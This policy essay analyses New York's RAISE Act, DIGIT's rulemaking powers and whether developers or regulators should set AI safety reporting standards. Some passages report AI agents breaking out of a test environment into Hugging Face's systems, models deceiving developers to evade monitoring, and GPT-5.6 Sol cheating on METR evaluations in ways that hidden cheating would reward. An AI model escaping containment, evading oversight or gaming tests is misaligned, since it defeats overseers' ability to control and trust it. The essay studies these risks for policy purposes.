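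A reporting template from DIGIT would fill in details, and choosing sensible ones takes technical knowledge. The template might require each quarterly summary to list the models in internal use, the access they had, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it relied on. The legislature has already decided that developers must report this kind of risk every quarter, and its findings call for "standardized" disclosures. Governor Hochul used similar language when she signed the original bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memo, which describes an agreement to require frameworks "with standardized criteria".

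The template would take developers some staff time to complete, but the office wouldn't have to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for better models. The template would probably survive a *Boreali* challenge, although free-speech and federal objections are a separate matter. A developer might do better to challenge individual questions. If DIGIT asked for the company's revenue forecasts, it would have trouble explaining how they relate to catastrophic risk.

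DIGIT wouldn't have to design the template alone. Delaney has proposed a single reporting standard for internal use that would serve SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Other states might also read New York's filings, since Section 1422 lets the office share reports with other government bodies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange them over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

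If DIGIT forbade the release of any model with more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule would be hard to defend even without *Boreali*, because section 1421 leaves the thresholds to the developer and nothing in the act restricts release. It looks even harder to defend under *Boreali*, because the office would be weighing the danger to the public against the model's benefits without guidance from the legislature, and technical expertise wouldn't settle the question.

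The legislative history helps the office even less than it helped the Public Health Council. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The replacement text, which had cleared both chambers by March 11, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, has no such prohibition. Because legislators agreed on a limit and then removed it, a court would almost certainly not let the office restore it.

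A less drastic option is for DIGIT to describe a common reference level, such as a given rise in novices' success at a laboratory task, and require developers to report whether each model reached it. Developers could keep their own thresholds and release whatever they liked. A company might object that the office was setting thresholds indirectly, and the objection would be stronger if the Attorney General treated every report that a model had reached the level as a sign of wrongdoing. But because the rule would only require reporting, it has a reasonable chance of surviving that objection.

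Some critics think the executive already has too much discretion. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that the Attorney General would have extraordinary freedom to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk", leaving legislators and voters little say as safety standards develop. That objection concerned a prohibition in the June 2025 bill that the legislature later dropped. A milder version still applies to section 1429, since DIGIT can change what developers must report without another legislative vote. But outsiders can object during the comment period, and *Boreali* stops the office from going much beyond reporting.

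### What California gave its agencies

California's SB 1047 inspired the original RAISE bill, as Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) explains. SB 1047 would have given state officials many more duties. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the computing thresholds that determined which models the law covered, issue binding requirements for audits, and publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry and for specialists in weapons and cybersecurity, would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

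| Power | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change which models the law covers | Yes, by regulation | Recommend changes only | Recommend changes only |
| Write binding rules on assessments or reports | Yes, for audits | No | Yes for existing reports; disputed for new ones |
| See the unredacted safety document | Yes, for the Attorney General | No express power | Only if section 1429 allows it |
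| Approve the safety document | No | No | No |
| Stop a dangerous release | The Attorney General could ask a court | No express power | No express power |

After the veto, California kept the reporting duties and left out most of the rulemaking. Its officials collect much the same documents as New York's, through a portal linked from the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they can't set rules for what a summary must contain.

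SB 1047 told the agency which regulations to write and when, whereas New York's DIGIT can choose what to regulate and may decide to write no regulations at all. DIGIT also has no board of specialists, which it would have to persuade but could also learn from.

### DIGIT's position in November 2026

The state opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These developers must register by January 1, 2027. The public will also be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT. The state can act against companies that don't register, but a spokeswoman gave no details about how.

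Governor Hochul also opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which she had announced in January with $55 million in donations and capital. SUNY, the state university system, describes it as an academic hub for technical research on the safety, security and transparency of AI systems. Infobae reports that the center will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center could supply some of the expertise that a financial regulator lacks. But DIGIT still can't reject a framework that the center's researchers consider weak. It can ask the company to improve the framework, or try to persuade the Attorney General that it doesn't comply with the act.

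EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17. DIGIT will write any rules, but a separately elected official will decide whether to sue over them. A template would be of little use if James's lawyers didn't think they could enforce it.

The act doesn't set DIGIT's staffing or budget. Large frontier developers must cover its costs in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the office cost a hypothetical $12 million a year and eight companies qualified, equal shares would be $1.5 million each. Shares based on revenue would put most of the bill on the few companies that belong to very large groups, such as Google. DIGIT will need a formula, so it could easily issue a regulation on fees before one on risk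 assessments.

The November accounts, including National Law Review's compliance guide, describe guidance and a portal but no proposed regulation on reporting. Ordinary rulemaking could no longer produce a binding template by the time the act takes effect, because a proposal in the *State Register* of November 18 would have stayed open for comment until January 17. But the first full quarter under the act ends on March 31, so a template that DIGIT proposed in early January could be in force before the summaries are due at the end of April, if the comments didn't force major changes.

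### What RAISE Act 2.0 would change

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, S10731, at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would let DIGIT limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

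The bill would also require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* adds that a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $90 million, which is 18 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. The current act allows a fine of up to $3 million for the same violation, unless the state can count it as several violations.

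The new bill would also change which developers are covered. It would apply to those that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. Under the current revenue test, a company could raise billions from investors, train a powerful model and stay outside most of the act because it hadn't sold anything yet.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the independent examiners were among the most important parts of the bill. He cited the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days to work.

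The present act may not even require a developer to report an incident like that. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to fit that description to be reportable. DIGIT could clarify the definition by regulation, but it couldn't expand the definition to include every escape.

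The power to limit computing would take DIGIT well beyond reporting. If a statute granted that power, developers could no longer argue that the office had invented it, which was a major problem in *Boreali*. They could still dispute when a limit was "necessary", since that depends on how much risk is acceptable. The examiners might affect the content of assessments sooner, because someone will have to decide what an examiner must know and check to get a license. Those conditions could become a testing standard even if DIGIT never formally issued one.

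New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative term. If S10731 does not pass before the term ends in December 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

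## The case for developers writing their own standards

CSIS compared AI companies' proposals with state bills and found that the companies generally preferred flexible requirements that let them decide the details of a risk assessment. The companies argue that developers know their models better than an agency can, that the science changes faster than regulations, and that companies will learn more by trying different methods than by all using the same one. Their trade associations add that detailed reporting takes safety staff away from safety work, and that companies may do no more than a fixed checklist requires.

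### Who makes the argument

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law covering only the largest developers. Each would publish a safety framework, certify that it follows the framework, and summarise its tests in a system card. Lying about compliance would be illegal. But each company would choose its own tests, because "evaluation methods become outdated within months due to the pace of technological change". Anthropic called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" for this reason. Its argument was partly about timing, since it expected requirements to develop as companies, officials and others agreed on best practices. In December 2025, Anthropic said it had endorsed SB 53 partly because the law left developers free to decide how to implement their safety measures.

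Industry associations were more hostile to New York's bill. In R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter to the state's legislative leaders, eight industry and policy groups warned that developers might spend too much time on "compliance checklists and fixed documentation criteria" that technological progress could make obsolete. One signatory, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still objected after the governor signed the act. In a letter to a state senate committee, CCIA (2026) argued that best practices should come from consulting the people who design and run AI systems rather than from prescriptive legislation.

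Coglianese and Crum make a more academic version of the argument in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They compare prescriptive rules to roadside guardrails, which are useful only if the builder knows where the road goes. They argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for such rules, and would instead put companies on a "leash", their term for the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer described two decades earlier.

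Coglianese and Crum still want regulators or other outsiders to audit companies' plans, because they expect that some companies would merely "go through the motions" without continuing oversight. They would also accept a prescriptive rule where the right response is obvious, such as one requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

### What developers know

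A developer knows how it trained a model, which prompts bring out its abilities and what earlier versions did in testing. An agency without that knowledge can easily write a rule that doesn't work as intended. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input to an AI system. The system could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban might stop its developer from finding and correcting the discrimination.

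The difference in expertise is probably large in New York at the moment. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that DIGIT got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only in September 2026. Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was previously the top lawyer and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company. That experience should help him design a reporting form, but it may not help him design a virology test. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that Department of Financial Services staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and DIGIT would soon hire more people.

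The state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That money has to pay for computer systems as well as staff. If $6 million went to staff who cost $200,000 each, DIGIT could employ 30 people. The whole budget is about 2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. DIGIT will probably struggle to match what such companies pay good researchers, especially if the companies offer shares.

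But an agency only has to know enough to write a sensible requirement, which is less than the developer knows. It can hire specialists, ask companies for information, or use outside evaluators. The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. Those agreements are voluntary, though, and it is uncertain whether DIGIT can demand information beyond what the RAISE Act lists.

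Outside reviewers can also notice risks that developers miss. In 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't consistently classify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. A reviewer wouldn't have needed to understand the software to ask for this, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the crash.

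The joint letter also objected to the annual independent audits required by the original RAISE bill because of their cost and delay. The legislature later removed the requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. Industry groups may have had good reasons to dislike the audits, but it is awkward to argue that regulators know too little while opposing one of the main ways they could learn more.

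### How quickly tests go out of date

Anthropic's claim that evaluation methods become outdated within months looks plausible for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated benchmark can no longer show which of the best models is strongest.

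Those scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems was faulty, and the best model in 2025 had solved every faulty problem without getting credit, its true score would have been about 47 percent. Even on this generous assumption, the corrections explain less than half of the rise.

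FrontierMath tests mathematics, but a benchmark for dangerous abilities could become outdated in the same way. If a regulation in mid-2025 had required developers to report their scores on FrontierMath's original problems, officials would now be collecting nearly useless figures and would have to amend the regulation to remove the faulty problems.

More realistic tests also go out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that represent steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other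 76 to use only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If novices would succeed 10 percent of the time without AI, their success rate with it might be anywhere from about 7 to 26 percent.

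The trial was too small to settle the question because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case 150 participants would have been enough. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. An agency that relied on the researchers' assumptions might have written a 150-person trial into its rule.

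Hong and colleagues also had to change their criteria. On the second day they added an easier standard for the first task because so few people were passing. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the amount of virus that participants had to produce. An ethics board could approve changes like these fairly quickly, whereas an agency might have to reopen its rule.

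Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, but the results described the models of the previous summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models during the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, and argue that biosecurity policy can't be "a static determination based on current models".

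All this is good evidence against writing a particular test into a regulation, but weaker evidence for leaving everything to developers. A company that had picked the same trial for its own framework would also have learned about last summer's models. The company's advantage is that it can switch to a better test immediately, though it could also drop a test because it disliked the result.

A rule that sets only the report format avoids the problem. DIGIT could require reports to give the numbers behind each result, the name and version of the test, the date, the model tested and whether its safeguards were on. These requirements would have worked for both FrontierMath and the laboratory trial. DIGIT could also ask whether a better model could still have scored higher, to identify saturated benchmarks.

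CCIA argues that a rule prescribing two-factor authentication, such as a password and a texted code, would soon have gone out of date and might have blocked passkeys, which let people log in with a cryptographic key stored on their device. That is a fair criticism of a rule that prescribes a login method. But a rule requiring companies to report how many accounts attackers had taken over could have stayed the same when passkeys arrived.

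DIGIT would still need to review its questions. An annual review would probably be fast enough for a list of facts about each test, but it would have been too slow for a rule that named FrontierMath, because the tier went from very difficult to saturated in little more than a year.

This approach can't make a developer choose a good test. A company could report every required detail of a test that its model was certain to pass or certain to fail. Readers could at least see what the company had done, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was adequate.

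### What companies learn by trying different methods

When nobody knows the best way to measure a risk, there is a reasonable case for letting developers try different methods. If an agency chose one method for everyone and that method missed a risk, every developer would miss it.

The evidence on novices and biology shows how useful a second method can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work and found that access to AI increased their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A reader of only this study might conclude that AI made novices far more capable, and a reader of only the laboratory trial that it hardly mattered. Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps novices answer questions about biology much more than it helps them do laboratory work, although the comparison is rough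 because the participants and tasks differed.

Readers can make even this rough comparison only because both studies reported a control group, success rates and a margin of uncertainty. Similarly, companies can learn from each other's experiments only if they describe them in enough detail, which is an argument for a common reporting standard.

When companies use different tests, it is also hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the tests or the models. Suppose one company's model helps 30 percent of novices pass test A, while another's helps 10 percent pass test B. The first model might be more dangerous, or test A might be easier. If both companies also ran one shared test, readers could begin to tell which. Each company could still add any tests it liked.

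Coglianese and Crum's version of the diversity argument is broader, because they are writing about all of AI, including self-driving cars, social media and software that classifies images, which clearly need different tests. DIGIT has to deal with only a handful of companies, all of which build general-purpose models and must assess the same short list of catastrophic risks. Coglianese and Crum point out that general-purpose models are harder to test than single-purpose ones, because people can use them for almost anything. That is a good reason not to prescribe one test of overall safety, but a much weaker objection to asking every developer the same questions about its biological tests.

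Their own proposal includes "standardized documentation" of a system's uses and possible failures. For riskier systems, they would consider more disclosure of test results, or even requiring a regulator to approve the company's plan. So someone could accept nearly all their argument and still want DIGIT to write a reporting template.

### Paperwork and checklists

The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, argued that the original RAISE bill would make models less safe. AI Alliance (2025) predicted a compliance bureaucracy that would "distract from existing risk identification and mitigation efforts". It also complained that the bill had no "clear standards for satisfactory procedures and mitigations". A detailed reporting standard from DIGIT might add to the bureaucracy, but it would help with the lack of clear standards.

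The time developers would lose depends on what DIGIT asks for. If three researchers each spent two weeks a quarter on a report, that would take 24 working weeks a year, which is about half of one person's time, or 2.5 percent of a 20-person safety team's time. If ten people each spent four weeks a quarter, the report would take about a sixth of the team's time, a serious loss when experienced safety researchers are scarce. Separate forms for New York, California and the European Union would take still more time, which is one reason for the single standard that Delaney proposed.

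The joint letter warned early on about the burden on New York's startups, but most of the final act's duties don't apply to them. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, by the industry campaign group American Innovators Network, claims that the act "duplicates existing safeguards but adds bureaucracy". If companies already take these precautions, describing them to the state should be fairly easy. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, doubted that companies always took them. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "we saw behavior that didn't add up to those commitments".

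A checklist could also discourage developers from doing more than it requires. If DIGIT listed four tests for biological risk, a developer that ran all four would have complied. A fifth test would cost money and might uncover something that delays a release. National Law Review describes a similar argument from Will Reinhart in *City Journal*, that companies' own measures, such as content filters, can evolve to improve safety in a way that a checklist in a bill can't.

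This is a real danger, but a company can go through the motions with its own plan just as easily as with a government checklist, and it can also make the plan short. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Even a mediocre checklist might have improved testing at the other four.

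An agency can reduce the danger by adding an open-ended requirement to the list, so that a developer can't comply just by filling in every box. Anthropic has since proposed such a requirement.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Eleven months after warning against rigid government standards, Anthropic published a more demanding proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, and wrote that "Self-assessment is not enough" (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The report would describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards the developer uses, and how much risk remains. Readers should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk as they would if they had all the developer's information. A company that left out an alarming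 result would fail this requirement even if its report covered every listed item.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic admits that there aren't yet enough mature organisations to do this work, and suggests that a government agency could eventually do it instead.

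The 2026 proposal expands government's role in other ways. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the law covers. It could "potentially" use rulemaking to update guidance, if there were safeguards against too much discretion. Anthropic also wants a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments and offers several options. Under one, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own view of the danger.

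Anthropic still wouldn't have the government choose the tests. Developers would describe how they evaluate each risk and which standards they rely on, much as they do under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's position has changed most on what a report must contain and who checks it. Its 2025 proposal asked for little more than a summary and a self-certification. If a legislature copied Anthropic's list of minimum contents into law, a standard drafted by one developer would bind every large developer.

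## The case for government writing the standards

People who want a government office to write the standards make three claims. A company that writes its own test has reason to write one it can pass, and to loosen it when it faces competition. Nobody can compare results when every company picks its own method. And a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little.

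These claims support different amounts of government involvement. A common scoring rule would be useful even if every developer were honest, while the incentive problem would exist with only one developer.

### Whether companies loosen their own rules

Companies that test their own products have a motive to be lenient, as do banks whose own risk models determine how much capital they must hold. Having that motive doesn't mean AI developers act on it, and the history of their safety frameworks is better evidence of whether they do.

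Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company called it a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that Anthropic had also planned to protect its model weights against theft by hostile states once its models became capable enough, but now only recommends this level of security for the whole industry.

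The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to the press, according to Firstpost.

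A less noticed change in the same rewrite comes closer to a company altering its own test. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

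The public record fits two explanations for why Anthropic removed the threshold. Anthropic may have expected its next model to cross it, or it may have concluded that nobody could apply the threshold with confidence, which may be a good reason to remove it. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it didn't think the model had crossed the threshold, which is some evidence against the first explanation. It would help if a company that changed a threshold had to report whether its current models would have crossed the old one.

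OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Under its revised Preparedness Framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. According to The Decoder, OpenAI would adjust its requirements only if this didn't increase the overall level of risk.

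That condition may not restrain a company much. Once one developer has released a dangerous model, a second can argue that its release adds little risk, and the first can then say the same about its next model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

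Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's rewrite but nevertheless came to favour it. They thought the company had three options. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, which it believed would leave less careful companies in the lead. It could keep the pledge and later use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they considered the best option. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which would include an overall judgement of the risk and cover some models it uses only internally.

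Because Anthropic publishes its policy, outsiders could at least see what had changed. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them thought the company had broken its commitments. Readers also pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic rewrote both within six weeks. But the criticism didn't lead Anthropic to restore the pledge that critics cared about.

Developers do sometimes report results that are bad for business. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 OpenAI put its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in its highest category for cyber risk. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that companies loosen their promises about safeguards and releases when they fear falling behind, but weaker evidence that they design tests to be easy.

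If each company loosens its rules only because it expects its rivals to do so, a rule that bound all of them would remove the excuse. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. But such a rule would have to set safeguards or limit releases, and DIGIT can write rules only about reporting. Anthropic complains that policymakers now prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, so an agency that set strict limits might come under pressure to loosen them too.

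### One test with three results

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR's measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

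The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Cheating means exploiting a fault in the test, or using a method the task forbids, instead of doing the work. The result depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours |
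| Leave them out | 71 hours | 95 percent interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The choice of how to count cheating also affects the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If METR had counted cheating as success for this model alone, the model would presumably have ranked ahead of both.

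An invented example shows how this happens. Model A attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the testers discard the four tasks it cheated on (three out of six), and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Model B never cheats and solves four of the ten, so it scores 40 percent under every rule. Model B looks more capable than Model A under the first rule and less capable under the other two.

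Without a common scoring rule, a company could accurately tell a safety regulator that its model succeeds 30 percent of the time and tell customers that it succeeds 70 percent of the time, by using a different scoring method for each. A rule that fixed the scoring would prevent this. It would also let readers compare different companies' models, if the companies ran the same tasks.

It is much less clear which rule an agency should have picked. METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might still be able to do it, and the more it cheats, the less capable it will seem, so a regulator might find a badly behaved model reassuring. Any cheating that testers miss also counts as success, so a model that got better at hiding its cheating would score higher.

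The other two methods also have problems. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes mixes up the ability to write software with the ability to exploit a test, though a regulator worried about cyberattacks may want to know about both.

If a regulation had fixed METR's usual method in 2025, OpenAI could have complied by reporting 11.3 hours, and officials would not have known that the same tests could produce a figure over 270 hours. Changing the rule would then have taken months. Even a fixed scoring rule wouldn't make everyone's figures comparable, because METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

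An agency could avoid choosing by requiring developers to report the result under each treatment, along with the number of cheating attempts and how the testers looked for them. METR published all three estimates voluntarily. The requirement would make the report slightly longer, but it wouldn't commit the state to a measure that might turn out to be poor.

METR doesn't sell a model, and it still got three answers from one set of tests. So the problem didn't come from a company picking a flattering method, and a government-written method would have had it too. In the end METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based largely on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A standard can't replace such a judgement with a number, though it can require a developer to explain it.

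OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information and says its conclusions didn't change, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A scoring rule wouldn't have affected OpenAI's right to block conclusions that drew on its confidential information.

### Whether penalties encourage vague promises

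In October 2024, before California or New York had these laws, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported several shortfalls, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and concluded that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility into" its policies.

A large developer that now put a three-month testing interval in the framework it files under SB 53 could face a penalty for missing it by three days, but it would be hard to catch breaking a promise to test "at appropriate intervals". Anthropic's change may have been sensible, but it shows how a company can respond to breaking a precise promise even when nobody can fine it. Coglianese and Lazer's warning that companies may plan less in order to avoid punishment seems to apply here.

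The best evidence on how vague frameworks are comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with quotations from the framework.

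Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, before its 2026 rewrite, with a median of 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that airlines developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 51 percent overall, with 75 percent on governance (the median is 20 percent) but only 28 percent on risk analysis (the median is 17 percent).

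This difference suggests that government could usefully start with rules on governance. An agency could require measures such as an internal audit fairly soon, because some companies have already committed to them and other industries have long used them. It would have little good practice to copy on risk analysis. This broadly matches Schuett and colleagues' advice to keep testing requirements general for now.

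The scores measure only what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They record whether a commitment exists without judging its quality, and another reviewer might grade some criteria differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 12 companies' frameworks without scoring them, so it can't be used to check the grades.

Stelling and colleagues published their review in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. The companies wrote their vague frameworks when no state could punish them for breaking a promise. The review's finding that vague frameworks are common therefore can't show that penalties cause the vagueness.

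OpenAI's behaviour since then is more relevant, though it is only one company. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the European Union. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If courts treat only the legal document as binding, a company can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where the state can't enforce them. The companies may also have a more innocent reason for separating the documents, since California and the European Union define the relevant risks differently and a company may want one document that fits both.

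OpenAI's legal document divides cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI promises only to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The section on accepting risk gives no numerical limit.

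Defenders of the present laws can point to New York's requirement for detail and to both states' ban on misleading statements. The requirement for detail could become strong, particularly if DIGIT defined what counts as enough. But for now, a company could describe its committees and procedures at length and still leave every decision to the committees' discretion.

The ban on misleading statements helps less, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is uninformative but not false. Vague promises also have more than one reasonable reading, which makes it easier for a company to use the good-faith excuse when it claims to have complied. The New York State Legislature limited this excuse to statements, so the excuse doesn't protect a company that breaks its framework. But the Attorney General would first have to prove what the framework required.

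### Alleged breaches in SB 53's first year

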